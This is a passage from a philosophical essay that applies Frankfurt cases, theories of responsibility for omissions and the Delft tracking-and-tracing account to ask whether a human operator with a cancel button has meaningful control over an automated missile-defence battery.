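Only the operator in version A fits Black's role. In version B, Black would be asleep, so he would no longer be a counterfactual intervener and Jones could do otherwise. In version C, Black's equipment would be unplugged, and in version D he would notice the twitch too late to act. Frankfurt avoided these problems by stipulating that Black is an excellent judge and that his methods work, but a military cannot stipulate this about its operators and consoles.

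Even version A differs from the original cases, because the operator has only a veto. Black can ensure that Jones does what Black wants, and the instructor can ensure that the car turns right. The operator can stop a launch, but she cannot make the battery fire if it fails to detect a missile. So although the battery fired at missile number 212, it could have not fired, and she could not have changed that. To match Black, she would need a second button that launched an interceptor.

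The most important difference is that Frankfurt and Fischer asked about the person who acts, while the debate about supervised weapons concerns the person who stands by. They argued that someone can guide an action without having an alternative. The supervisor has power over the outcome, and the question is whether she can be in control without guiding anything. Fischer's conclusion doesn't settle this. Sally's case shows that a person can have guidance without the power to make things go otherwise, but it doesn't prove that a person can have that power without guidance, or that the power alone would fall short of control.

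The instructor is better evidence, although neither Fischer nor Frankfurt discusses him in this way. It is natural to say that Sally steered the car round the corner and that the instructor was in charge of the lesson. In Fischer's terms, the instructor has control over the car while Sally controls it. The operator in version A likewise has control over the launches, but her power is narrower than regulative control as Fischer and Ravizza define it, since she can only stop an interceptor from leaving and cannot freely guide it to one target or another.

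### What follows for the operator

Frankfurt's reasoning appears to count against the operator's control. Everything would have happened just as it did without Black, and likewise the battery in version A would have fired the same 500 interceptors at the same targets without the operator. If control depends on what explains the outcome, she seems to contribute nothing.

That conclusion does not follow, because the fact that an outcome would have happened anyway is not enough to make something irrelevant to it. In Frankfurt's own case, Smith would also have died if Jones had decided to spare him, because Black would have stepped in, but nobody concludes that Jones's decision played no part in the killing. We have to look at the *actual sequence*, the events that led to the outcome. In version A, those events include ten seconds without a cancel signal. No signal comes because of the operator's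 judgement, so the question is whether a missing signal can be her contribution.

Suppose, following Frankfurt's footnote about machines, that the military replaced the operator with an automatic cut-off that would cancel exactly the launches she would have cancelled. All 500 attacks would go ahead as before, and the battery would still spare the airliner. Power over the outcome would be the same, but no human would have it. If we think this change loses something important, we must value the operator's judgement for more than its effect on which launches go ahead. Otherwise, we have no reason to insist on a human supervisor unless people are more reliable than the cut-off.

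Conclusions about responsibility are harder to carry over from the original cases to a weapon and its supervisor. Frankfurt concluded that Black's presence does not change Jones's responsibility, but he did not conclude that Black has none. If Sally turned into a crowd and the instructor watched without touching his brake, many people would blame him at least as much as her. And in Frankfurt's case we can still blame Jones, whatever we conclude about Black.

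The battery cannot take Jones's place. Its software might pass a crude version of the reasons-responsiveness test, since it is supposed to hold its fire when the target is an airliner. But Fischer requires an agent who can recognise some reasons as moral reasons, which the battery cannot do. It also does not believe that it is a fair target for blame, so it does not own its mechanism in the sense required. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the battery therefore has no guidance control of the attacks, although it performs most of the tasks involved in them.

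The need for somebody to be responsible does not give the operator any influence over the battery, so it does not show that she controls it. Perhaps the commander is responsible for having switched the battery on, or perhaps nobody is responsible for a particular launch. Still, the operator may bear more responsibility for the battery's attacks than Black does for Jones's deed, although neither of them intervenes. Jones freely decides to kill, whereas only a machine stands between the operator and the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven respond to the difficulty by extending guidance control to whole systems of people and machines.

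### Frankfurt against Frankfurt

Frankfurt's two papers treat unused powers differently. In 1969, what Black would have done has no bearing on Jones's responsibility. In 1978, what the coasting driver would have done is the reason why the car moves under his guidance. Di Nucci argues that nobody can accept both the case of Black and Jones and the guidance account of action. The argument has five steps:

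1. To refute the principle, Frankfurt must show that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith.
2. He tries to show this by describing only two possible scenarios, in both of which Jones kills Smith.
3. In the scenario where Black intervenes, Black controls Jones's brain, and Jones cannot prevent, adjust or inhibit his own movements.
4. According to the 1978 paper, movements that a person does not guide are not his actions.
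5. So if Black intervenes, Jones does not kill Smith, and Frankfurt has not shown that Jones could not have avoided killing him.

Di Nucci compares Jones under Black's control to a policeman's baton. If anyone kills Smith in that scenario, it is Black. Di Nucci also thinks that Jones could reasonably claim to have avoided the killing, because Jones was going to do something else, which is why Black had to step in, and Jones did not kill Smith.

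One possible reply is that Black might grab the wheel just long enough to put the car on the right exit, then let Jones drive the rest of the way. Jones would then guide most of what happened. Di Nucci answers that Jones would go back to his original plan as soon as he regained control. Black would have to either keep correcting him, which amounts to taking over, or go back to watching him, which recreates the original situation.

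This answer works best against direct control of the brain. Frankfurt also allowed Black to use a potion that produces an irresistible compulsion. A compelled Jones could not give up the plan, but he might still choose his moment and correct his aim. The 1978 paper does not specify which corrections a person must be able to make, so it is unclear whether he would be guiding the killing.

Fischer's work suggests a different reply, which accepts that Jones would not be acting if Black took over. Fischer made the same observation in 1982, but used it against the principle. When people say that responsibility requires an alternative, they mean that the person could have done something else through his own practical reasoning, which Jones could not do if Black moved him like a puppet. Even if Jones would technically avoid killing Smith in that scenario, this seems too weak an alternative to explain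 why he is responsible when he does kill him. This reply is convincing about responsibility, but it gives up Frankfurt's claim that Jones would perform the same action in both scenarios.

Di Nucci makes his most relevant point for supervised weapons in a footnote. He suggests that, on the guidance view, Black takes part even when he does nothing, because he can still intervene in, correct or inhibit what Jones does. If so, the operator in version A takes part in all 500 attacks.

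This suggestion is hard to accept because it implies that Black would take part in killing Smith by sitting still, and that the instructor would take part in steering the car with his arms folded. Hendrickx's breathing objection also applies, since being able to intervene in a process does not by itself make it something a person does. A defender might answer that Black, unlike someone who breathes without thinking, watches Jones closely and is satisfied with how things are going. That is a better reason to count him as a participant, but it relies on his watching and judging, while Di Nucci's footnote mentions only his capacity to intervene.

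Someone could also accept both of Frankfurt's papers by saying that they address different questions. Unused powers might help determine whose action something is without affecting how responsible the person is for it. Di Nucci would object that the two questions are not fully separate, because Frankfurt's 1969 argument depends on what counts as Jones's action. Either way, a defender of supervised weapons cannot use whichever paper is more convenient. If the operator in version A controls the launches because she could cancel them, as the 1978 paper suggests, then she loses that control in version C, where the button is dead. The 1969 paper cannot restore her control, since it shows at most that she may be responsible without it.

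### The dilemma objection

Many philosophers reject Frankfurt's case for a reason unrelated to guidance. Black needs some sign, such as the twitch, of what Jones is about to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma this creates. If the sign guarantees the decision, an earlier cause has already settled what Jones will do, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide otherwise after Black has seen it, so he has an alternative. Either way, Frankfurt has not described a man who is clearly responsible and clearly has no alternative.

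Fischer answers by accepting, for the sake of argument, that the sign guarantees the decision. He leaves open whether Jones is responsible, but argues that if Jones is not, Black cannot be the reason, even though Black removes his alternative, because Black only watches and has no effect on him. Others have tried to repair the case so that the decision is not guaranteed. In Derk Pereboom's example, Joe is thinking of cheating on his taxes. He could choose honesty only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him, and a device in his brain would make him cheat as soon as one did. None occurs to him, though one could have at any moment, and he cheats on his own while the device stays idle.

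Other critics accept that Black would intervene, but say that Jones still has a small alternative, a "flicker of freedom", because he could have failed to kill Smith *on his own*. Fischer replies that the mere possibility of a different event is not an ability to do otherwise. If someone has no alternatives and is not responsible, adding the chance that he might have blushed involuntarily, and so caused Black to step in, could hardly make him responsible. William Rowe complained that Fischer simply defines such alternatives as too weak to matter. Fischer admitted that the argument rests partly on intuition, and said that philosophers can seldom expect more on a question like this. The blushing example is persuasive against accidental flickers, but less so if Jones can deliberately hold back from deciding to kill Smith, even though Black then takes over.

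The question about weapons depends little on who wins this dispute. Whether an earlier cause settled Jones's decision matters because Jones could be morally responsible for it. The battery can't be morally responsible, so it doesn't matter if its radar data and software fully determine which target it picks. The operator also doesn't need to predict the choice from a twitch, because her screen displays it after the system has chosen and, in version A, while there is still time to stop the launch.

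The Principle of Alternative Possibilities does matter for the supervisor, who is human. Under the principle, a person is responsible *only if* she could have done otherwise, so an alternative is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. If the principle is true, a supervisor may need a working button before anyone can hold her responsible for the attacks. If it is false, as Frankfurt argues, she may not need one. Either way, it doesn't follow that a supervisor with a working button is in control.

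The dispute matters most in version C. If the principle is true, the operator with the dead button is not responsible for the launches, though she might be responsible for deciding to let them happen. Some defenders of the principle try to protect it from Frankfurt's case by saying that Jones keeps a *general ability* to do otherwise, just as a good driver stranded without a car can still drive, in the sense that he has the skill. In that sense the operator can cancel attacks too, because she knows how and only the dead button prevents her. This may help to explain why we think well of her, but her general ability can't save the passengers of an airliner if the button doesn't work.

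In version D, the operator can cancel any launch, so she has an alternative each time. But if the battery shot down an airliner and someone blamed her, she could ask what she should have done. She could not tell the airliner from a missile in ten seconds, and cancelling every launch would have left the airfield undefended. David Widerker used this kind of question to defend the principle, arguing that we should not blame people when we cannot say what they ought to have done instead. Here the same argument excuses someone who did have an alternative, because she had no way of knowing when to use it.

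The operator in version B could have stopped the attacks, because her button works and she could have looked at the screen. The Principle of Alternative Possibilities therefore does not excuse her. Frankfurt's narrower principle does not excuse her either, because she let the attacks go ahead because she wasn't paying attention, not because she was unable to stop them. If she is responsible for an attack, it is for failing to prevent it, and Frankfurt's argument about what Jones *did* does not settle when a person is responsible for something she failed to do.

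## The drowning child and the cancel button: responsibility for not stopping an attack

If the battery fires at an airliner and its supervisor does nothing, the complaint against her is that she failed to stop it. Philosophers call a failure to act an *omission*. Fischer uses the word so broadly that it covers our not stopping the Earth's rotation. Randolph Clarke, another American philosopher, reserves it for cases in which some norm or ideal calls for the act, according to *Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless's review of his 2014 book. Nothing called for the supervisor to cancel any of the 500 correct attacks, so letting them proceed was not an omission in Clarke's sense. It would be an omission if the 501st target were an airliner and she let the interceptor go.

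### The man on the beach

In Fischer and Ravizza's thought experiment *Sharks*, John is walking on a beach when he sees a drowning child. He thinks he could easily save the child, but he doesn't bother to try, and the child dies. John doesn't know that there were sharks in the water that would have eaten him before he reached the child. Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that John is not responsible for failing to save the child.

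Fischer says that John may well still be responsible for deciding not to help the child and for not trying. We can condemn that decision as harshly as if the water had been safe, because John knew nothing about the sharks and his motives were the same. But the child would have drowned whatever he decided. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob sees a man being robbed and beaten outside his house and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. Every phone in the city is out of order, so we can blame Bob for not trying to call, but not for failing to get through.

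Credit works the same way. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, a criminal is tempted to rob an elderly driver whose car has a flat tyre, but decides against it. The Mafia has hidden drugs in the car, and its gunmen would have shot anyone who threatened the driver. The criminal may deserve some credit for not trying, but none for the fact that he did not rob the driver.

The operator in version C resembles this criminal. She deserves credit for judging 500 targets correctly and choosing not to interfere, even though her button was dead and she could not have interfered anyway. John's counterpart would be a callous operator at the same console who recognises an airliner and doesn't bother to press. We can blame her for not trying, although pressing would not have saved the passengers. The conscientious operator in version C does press when she sees the airliner, so we can't blame her.

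### Do omissions need alternatives?

Fischer compares John with Matthew, who sees a drowning child and immediately swims out to save it. If Matthew had considered staying on the beach, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water. He deserves praise even though he could not have done otherwise. The two cases suggest that a person can be responsible for an action, but not for an omission, without having had an alternative. Fischer and Ravizza defended this asymmetry in 1991. For omissions, they accepted Peter van Inwagen's *Principle of Possible Action*, which holds that a person is responsible for failing to do something only if she could have done it.

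According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fischer explained the asymmetry by arguing that responsibility requires some kind of control. A person who acts can guide the action, but a person who omits to act has nothing to guide, so the only control available is the power to do otherwise. Whiteley's master's thesis, *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility* (1992), defended the asymmetry partly because it kept responsibility tied to control. This reasoning would suit a defender of supervised weapons, because it implies that the only control a supervisor who does nothing can have is her power to cancel.

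Frankfurt objected in 1994 with a companion case, which Clarke calls *Sloth*. There are no sharks, but if John had started to think about saving the child, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought away. In Clarke's version, someone monitoring John's mind would have prevented him from deciding to save the child. John never thinks seriously about helping, so nothing interferes with him. He could not have saved the child, yet he seems fully responsible for not doing so.

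Alison McIntyre drew the same contrast with a forest ranger, who resembles a weapons supervisor because preventing disaster is part of the job. The ranger believes a backfire would stop an approaching fire, but is too lazy to light one. In one version, the ranger's fuel has leaked and the matches are wet. In the other, the equipment works, but a neurologist would have prevented the ranger from deciding to use it. The ranger could not have stopped the fire in either version, but seems responsible for the lost forest only in the version with working equipment.

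Fischer and Ravizza then gave up the asymmetry. In their revised theory, which Fischer set out in 1997, responsibility for an omission requires guidance control of the omission. For an omission with effects in the outside world, the theory adapts the two-stage test for the consequences of an action:

1. The person's failure to move in a certain way must come from her own moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer takes this to be the mechanism behind whatever she did instead, such as walking on along the beach.
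2. The outcome must be sensitive to that failure, again leaving out any new triggering event.

John fails at the second stage in *Sharks* but passes both stages in *Sloth*, because the irresistible desire plays no part in what he actually does and the child would have lived if he had swum out. In 2017 Fischer changed his mind again and accepted that responsibility for omissions of this more complex kind requires an alternative.

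The operator in version C also fails at the second stage. She would move her hand if she had a good reason, but the launch would go ahead anyway. So even a philosopher who thinks that responsibility never requires alternatives can insist on a working button, and Frankfurt's case of Black and Jones gives no reason to drop that requirement.

### Sharks in a pen

Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, argues that the revised theory gives wrong answers in cases where something would have changed if John had set out to save the child. Suppose the sharks are in a pen, and a bad man would release them if anyone tried to save the child. Fischer and Ravizza hold John responsible in this case because they treat the release as a triggering event and leave it out of the test. Clarke disagrees because John's attempt would have failed just as surely as if the sharks were already loose.

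Clarke also reverses the example. The sharks are loose, but if John had jumped in, a marine biologist would have lured them into a pen and John would have saved the child. If we leave out the biologist, as we left out the bad man, we would have to conclude that John is not responsible. Clarke thinks John obviously could be, because all he had to do was try.

Each of these cases has a counterpart at the missile console, in which the operator sees an airliner and does not try to cancel the attack.

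| Case | If John had set out to help | At the console | Responsible, for Fischer and Ravizza? | Responsible, for Clarke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sharks* | Sharks would have eaten him | The cable is broken | No | No |
| *Sloth* | He would have saved the child, but a monitor would have kept him from deciding to | The button works, but something would have kept her from deciding to press | Yes | Yes |
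| Penned sharks | A bad man would have released the sharks | The cable works, but a saboteur would have cut it as she reached for the button | Yes | No |
| Baited sharks | A biologist would have removed the sharks | The cable is broken, but a technician would have mended it in time | No, on Clarke's reading | Yes |

Clarke proposes that a person is responsible for omitting to do something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to. For the supervisor at the console, this condition is almost the same as being able to intervene, since both depend on what would happen if she gave the command. I think Clarke is right about the saboteur and the technician. The passengers need to know whether pressing the button would save them, and it doesn't matter to them whether the cable fails before she reaches for the button or while she is reaching.

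Clarke adds an exception, using an example from Carolina Sartorio. Someone puts sharks in the water to make sure nobody can save a drowning child, and the next day he watches a child drown. He can no longer save the child, but he may still be responsible because he created the obstacle. Similarly, an operator who had cut her own cable could not use the cut cable as an excuse.

Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, doubts that anyone can find a principled way to separate the stories in which the man is responsible from those in which he is not. Replacing the loose sharks with penned ones seems too small a change to affect John's responsibility. So does replacing the penned sharks with a monitor who would prevent him from deciding to save the child, or replacing that monitor with one who would have forced him to save the child. But if none of these changes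 matters, and John is not responsible in *Sharks*, then a man in Matthew's position deserves no credit for a rescue that he chose and carried out.

Swenson accepts this result and keeps the requirement of alternatives for actions too. One could also argue in the other direction and hold John responsible in *Sharks*, which would make the callous operator responsible for the airliner even though her button doesn't work. Swenson finds the verdict on *Sharks* more secure than the one on Frankfurt's Jones, partly because *Sharks* is more realistic. A broken cable is more realistic still, so it seems safer to keep the verdict on version C and leave the theory unsettled.

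### Does an unpressed button cause a launch?

The operator might contribute to a launch simply by not sending a cancel signal. Whether a missing signal can be a cause is part of a wider dispute about omissions, and Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, approaches it with an example that also involves buttons. A chemical leak will blow up a plant unless two buttons in different rooms go down at the same moment. Two employees, one at each button, have no time to contact each other. Each decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a variant, a safety mechanism is supposed to press the second button, but the button sticks. Sartorio argues as follows:

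1. In the variant, the first employee's inaction does not cause the explosion, because pressing one button would not have prevented it. If it did count as a cause, a doctor who left an inoperable tumour alone would cause the patient's death.
2. The first employee has the same causal influence in both cases. It makes no difference whether the second button stays up because it is stuck or because a colleague is reading.
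3. So the first employee's inaction does not cause the explosion in the original case either.
4. Yet the first employee is responsible for the explosion in the original case. The plant blew up because two people behaved badly, and it would be strange if each one's bad behaviour excused the other.
5. So a person can be responsible for an outcome without causing it.

Stopping a launch also takes both a button press and a working cable. If the cable has simply worn out, the callous operator is like the employee in the variant. Her inaction does not cause the crash, and she escapes responsibility for it by luck. But suppose a technician knew about the fault and read a magazine instead of repairing it. By Sartorio's reasoning, the operator and the technician would both be responsible for the crash. Clarke's condition would still excuse the operator, since she could not have cancelled the launch.

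It is uncomfortable to make her responsibility depend on why a cable failed when she didn't know that it had. But excusing her is awkward too, because the technician could point out that repairing the cable would have made no difference with her on duty, and then nobody would be responsible for the crash.

In versions A, B and D, pressing the button would have prevented the launch, so Sartorio's argument does not rule out counting the operator's inaction as a cause. But then too many other people would count as causes as well. If my failure to water a plant causes its death, so does the Queen of England's, since the plant would also have lived if she had watered it. Likewise, anyone on the base who could have cut the battery's power would help to cause each launch. The operator stands out because cancelling wrong attacks is her job, but that is a fact about her duties, not about causation.

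Nelkin and Rickless explain that Clarke, in his 2014 book, treats most omissions as mere absences, so when he forgets to buy milk, nothing exists that is his omission. His wife's disappointment still "results" from the omission, in the sense that she would not have been disappointed if he had kept his mind on the errand. Clarke takes no position on whether omissions can be causes. Nelkin and Rickless reply that he may have to, because something that doesn't exist cannot cause anything, unless causation doesn't require two existing things.

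Neither approach separates version A from version B. In both versions, the launch would not have happened if the operator had pressed the cancel button, whether we call her inaction a cause or merely say that the launch results from it. Someone who holds a causal control view therefore cannot show that the attentive operator is in control just by proving that omissions are causes, because the same proof would put the daydreamer in control too.

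### Failing to notice

The daydreamer in version B never decides to let an airliner die, so she is less like John than like the man who forgot the milk. Clarke considers tracing responsibility for such lapses back to something the person did earlier. On this approach, the operator would be responsible for missing the airliner if:

- she was responsible for some earlier action that led, in an unproblematic way, to her thinking about something else;
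- she still had the power to form an intention to cancel; and
- she would have been able to cancel if she had formed it.

Clarke also suggests that tracing may be unnecessary because a person can be directly responsible for a lapse. If the shop had run out of milk, however, he would not be responsible for failing to buy any, only perhaps for failing to try. By the same reasoning, a daydreamer whose button does not work is to blame for not watching, but not for the crash.

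The 2014 book adds a test of blame for people who don't realise they are failing in a duty. They are blameworthy if they were free to fulfil the duty and if their lack of awareness falls below a standard that suits their abilities and situation. Nelkin and Rickless point out a problem with basing this standard partly on a person's past success. Someone with a good memory who has seldom bothered to use it would face a standard so low that she could hardly fall below it. The same would be true of an operator who had ignored 500 engagements. The standard for a missile operator therefore has to come from her job. By that standard, the operator in version B is to blame, but the operator in version D, who is watching as closely as anyone could, is not.

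Fischer's theory works less well for version B. It holds that the mechanism behind her omission is the one behind what she did instead, which was daydream. If we keep the daydreaming fixed, she may not respond to anything on the screen, and under the theory her inattention would then excuse her. Fischer could reply that the mechanism is her ordinary way of directing her attention, which would respond to a good enough reason to look up. But the theory has no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

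### Override as control over the controller

Miller gives the unused veto a more positive role. Building on his 2016 book *Shooting to Kill*, he calls the ability to override a weapon a kind of "meta control", meaning that the supervisor controls whether the machine keeps control of the weapon. In his view, a machine can control a weapon without having a mind, as long as it causes the weapon to act, uses data, selects among options, corrects itself through feedback and works with some independence from other controllers. The battery's software meets these conditions.

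A supervisor with meta control can shut the weapon down or take over from the machine. Miller expects her to do so rarely, because the weapon fights much worse under human control. He also supposes that shutting it down leaves her side no worse off than if nobody had switched on machine control. The missile operator has less power, since she can cancel launches but cannot aim or fire the interceptors herself. Cancelling also doesn't fully restore her earlier position, because the incoming missile gets closer while she decides.

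Commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy any of Miller's three types of supervised weapon. The types differ in whether an override is merely physically possible or also *practicable*, meaning that someone could base it on an informed and reasonably reliable judgement.

| Override | Example | What people can soundly judge in time | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicable for each attack | The battery in version A | Every target and every attack | The operator, perhaps jointly with the commander and others, for the use of force |
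| Practicable for the engagement as a whole | A ship's air defences against a squadron of crewed aircraft, with no civilians present | Whether to start firing, and whether to stop | The commanders for the outcome, and the operator (perhaps with the commander) for a wrong decision about overriding |
| Merely physical | Defence against a suicide attacker bringing a hugely destructive bomb to a city | Neither the target nor the attack | The commanders who jointly chose to deploy and use the weapon |

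The first example is from the missile battery, and the other two are Miller's. On the ship, an operator who lets the defences run through fifty launches makes one continuing decision rather than fifty. She can be at fault for letting them run when she should have stopped them, or for stopping them against her standing procedures.

Miller's account sensibly implies that the operator in version B is responsible for not using the override, since she had enough time and information to judge the airliner and the override was therefore practicable. But if meta control is an ability, she also had meta control, and she exercised as much of it over the 500 correct attacks as the attentive operator did. Miller's general definition of human control could exclude her, because it requires responsiveness to reasons in exercising control. He does not explain how that requirement applies to someone who exercises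 her control by doing nothing.

Version D shows why it matters whether an override is practicable. An engineer would find nothing wrong with the button, and the operator meets Clarke's condition because she could cancel any launch she intended to cancel. But her job requires an intention to cancel *only if the target is an airliner*, and she could not carry out that intention.

Miller's types depend on the surroundings as well as the length of the window. If the airfield were in a desert with no civilian or friendly aircraft nearby, the operator in version D would not need to judge each target. It might be enough for her to know that a mass attack was under way and that the battery was working. If airliners began crossing the area, her override would become merely physical, even though she and the console had not changed.

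In version C she has no override. Miller distinguishes a weapon's design from its use, so we can say that her battery is designed with a human on the loop but used with the human out of the loop. He would prohibit the use of such a weapon.

### Control in name only?

A critic could say that a merely physical override is not real control. Suppose that five of the battery's 500 targets were airliners and that the operator in version D, unable to tell which, cancelled every tenth launch. On average she would save half an airliner and let through 49.5 enemy missiles. However many launches she cancels, she can expect to stop the same proportion of attacks on missiles as on airliners. Her button lets her reduce the firing but does not help her direct it away from airliners. Miller himself says that meaningful control must at least be effective, and that an effective controller must know what the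 weapon is doing.

Miller places responsibility on the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon, so this account does not require the operator at the console to have control. Suppose that only one in five of the weapon's chosen targets is a real attacker, that each real attacker would kill 10,000 people, and that each interception kills 50 innocent people. Five interceptions would then kill 250 innocent people and save 10,000. These figures are invented, but Miller describes a case in which the weapon's choice of target is probably wrong and failing to stop a real attacker would be disastrous. The commanders can do this calculation a week in advance, and nothing the operator sees in her ten seconds can improve it. Miller adds that if the commanders plan for such attacks, using the weapon may become part of their duty, and they are then also responsible for failing to use it.

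The example of the man who put sharks in the water supports Miller on this point. The man cannot excuse himself by saying that nobody could have reached the child, because he caused that himself. The commanders likewise made it impossible for anyone to recognise an airliner in time. Unlike him, they had a good reason, which may justify what they did, but they are still responsible for it.

However, answering the critic this way means giving up the claim that the operator has control. It also makes Miller's ban on out-of-the-loop weapons harder to defend. Commanders who deployed a weapon with no cancel button would be just as responsible for what it did, and Miller says the same of those who knowingly deploy unpredictable weapons. If the danger to a city can justify a weapon whose override nobody can use sensibly, it seems it could also justify the same weapon without the override.

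Miller might answer that there is no good reason to leave the button out, since the operator could still use it if the weapon malfunctioned or if someone radioed in time to say that the target was an ally. But in those situations she would have a sound basis for pressing it, so her override would be practicable. In the remaining cases the button does nothing useful, and it may do harm by giving investigators someone to blame, as some Patriot crews found after the accidents in Iraq in 2003. Miller's account gives no reason to blame an operator whose override was merely physical. She could not have done better in the time she had, but her commanders might have closed the airspace to airliners or placed a radar further out to give her more warning.

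## The Delft theory: control over a weapon without a hand on the switch

Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns how one person's decision comes about. Soldiers who use an automatic weapon act through a machine, a crew and a chain of command, and nobody may ever consider the particular target the weapon hits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who developed their theory at Delft University of Technology, argue that people can still control such an attack. In their theory, the supervisor's veto matters only for its effect on the behaviour of the whole system.

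### From one mind to a whole system

Philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers hold that a mind can extend into tools and surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this idea and treat an automatic weapon as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. They apply Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to the whole mechanism, including its sensors, software, screens and operators. They call their version of responsiveness to reasons *tracking* and their version of ownership of the mechanism *tracing*.

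The Delft theory counts a supervisor who only stands by as part of the system. To know what the missile battery would do with an airliner on its screen, we have to consider how the operator would react as well as what the software would do. Fischer, by contrast, left out the instructor when he tested whether Sally guides the car, because the instructor's controls played no part in the turn she made.

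### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between people and the final effect. To explain what "respond" means, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used the idea of tracking to define knowledge.

Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. You fetch a coffee, come back to see Federer serving for the match, and switch off the television, sure that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play while you were in the kitchen, and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two men. Play later resumes and Federer does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know that he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. For Nozick, a person knows something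 only if:

1. it is true;
2. she believes it;
3. if it were not true, she would not believe it; and
4. if it were true, she would believe it.

The last two conditions are *subjunctive conditionals*, claims about what would happen in other circumstances. The ordinary "if–then" of logic is too weak here. In logic, "if target 212 was an airliner, the battery held its fire" is true because target 212 was not an airliner. The subjunctive version, "if target 212 had been an airliner, the battery would have held its fire", may well be false.

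A record of 500 correct attacks therefore doesn't prove that a battery tracks anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A battery that fired at anything fast coming from the north would also have a perfect record until it fired at an airliner coming from that direction.

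A weapon has to pass two such tests. The system would have to register a morally important difference in the facts, such as the presence of children at the target, and it would have to act differently if the people behind it had different moral reasons. Neither test requires perfection, and the two philosophers accept that somebody may have to set a threshold for how reliable the system must be. Whether it passes can also depend on what its users know. A cockpit gauge that always shows ten per cent too much fuel tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who don't.

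The people whose reasons count may be designers, commanders or legislators, and need not include the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the choice to be decided case by case.

### Tracing

We blame a drunk driver for a crash even if he was too drunk to drive well, because we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this tracing from one person to everyone who designs, deploys or operates a system. They require at least one of these people to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

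At least one person must meet both halves of the condition. Programmers may know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

The condition also creates duties before anything goes wrong. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that can swerve the aircraft by themselves, though a pilot can override them. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot must check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he may have to do, and that designers must make such checks feasible. In version C, the operator's cancel button is dead, perhaps because nobody tested the connection. If so, responsibility traces back to whoever was supposed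 to test it, whether that was the operator or a technician.

### Three counterfactuals

Arguments about vetoes often slide between three claims about what could or would happen.

| Claim | In the missile battery | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The person could stop the system | A cancel command would keep the interceptor in its tube | Steward and Levy on control, Clarke on omissions, and Miller, who usually also wants time and information for a sound judgement |
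| The person would stop the system if there were reason | The operator would notice the airliner and press in time | Frankfurt, who also requires the driver's brakes to work |
| The system itself would behave differently if there were reason | The airliner would survive, whoever or whatever prevented the attack | Fischer and Ravizza for a mechanism in one person, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven for people and machines together |

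A working button and a supervisor who is ready to use it are enough to make the whole system responsive, but they aren't necessary, because software that recognised airliners and did not fire on them would make the system responsive with nobody at the console. Hendrickx's causal control view gives all three claims a smaller role because it starts from what a person actually does.

In the four versions of the battery, the software would have fired at the airliner, so only the operator could have made the system respond.

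| Version | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A: attentive, working button | Holds, because she supplies the response that the software lacks | Holds, if she understands the battery and her own responsibility |
| B: inattentive, working button | Fails | Can hold, since she is still in a position to understand both |
| C: attentive, dead button | Fails | Holds only if somebody was in a position to discover the fault and to see that they would answer for it |
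| D: attentive, too little time | Fails | Holds if the commander knows that ten seconds is too short and accepts responsibility; fails if she trusts the operator to catch mistakes and nobody else fills the gap |

Under the Delft theory, only version A is under meaningful human control. We reached the same verdict earlier by requiring both an informed judgement and a working connection to the launcher. But the Delft theory also accepts the operator who reads a novel beside a perfect alarm, or an automatic cut-off that replaces her, as long as somebody meets the tracing condition. It requires that the airliner would survive, but it doesn't require a human to judge each target.

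Under this theory, therefore, a veto is not sufficient for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that someone can be present and able to intervene but lack the information or the options to do it well, like a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. They also never say that a veto is necessary. If the battery's own software reliably spared airliners, tracking could hold in all four versions, whether the operator was daydreaming or her cable had failed.

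### The driver who could have braked

In 2016 a Tesla Model S on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the driver. Tesla defended itself by saying that he had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, agree that the car would have stopped if he had braked in time, but deny that his ability to brake put the car under meaningful human control.

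They distinguish *proximal* reasons, which are close to a particular movement, from *distal* reasons, which are more general and further away in time. The Tesla responded well to proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, but badly to the driver's distal reason to arrive alive, because it detected neither the lorry nor his inability to help. A better car would have detected that he wasn't reacting, slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane, so more automation can mean more human control.

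For version B, the equivalent would be a console that detects when the operator stops watching. What the console should do next is less clear. A car can pull over, but a battery that suspends its launches during an attack leaves the airfield undefended. The console could call a second operator, if she could take over within the ten seconds.

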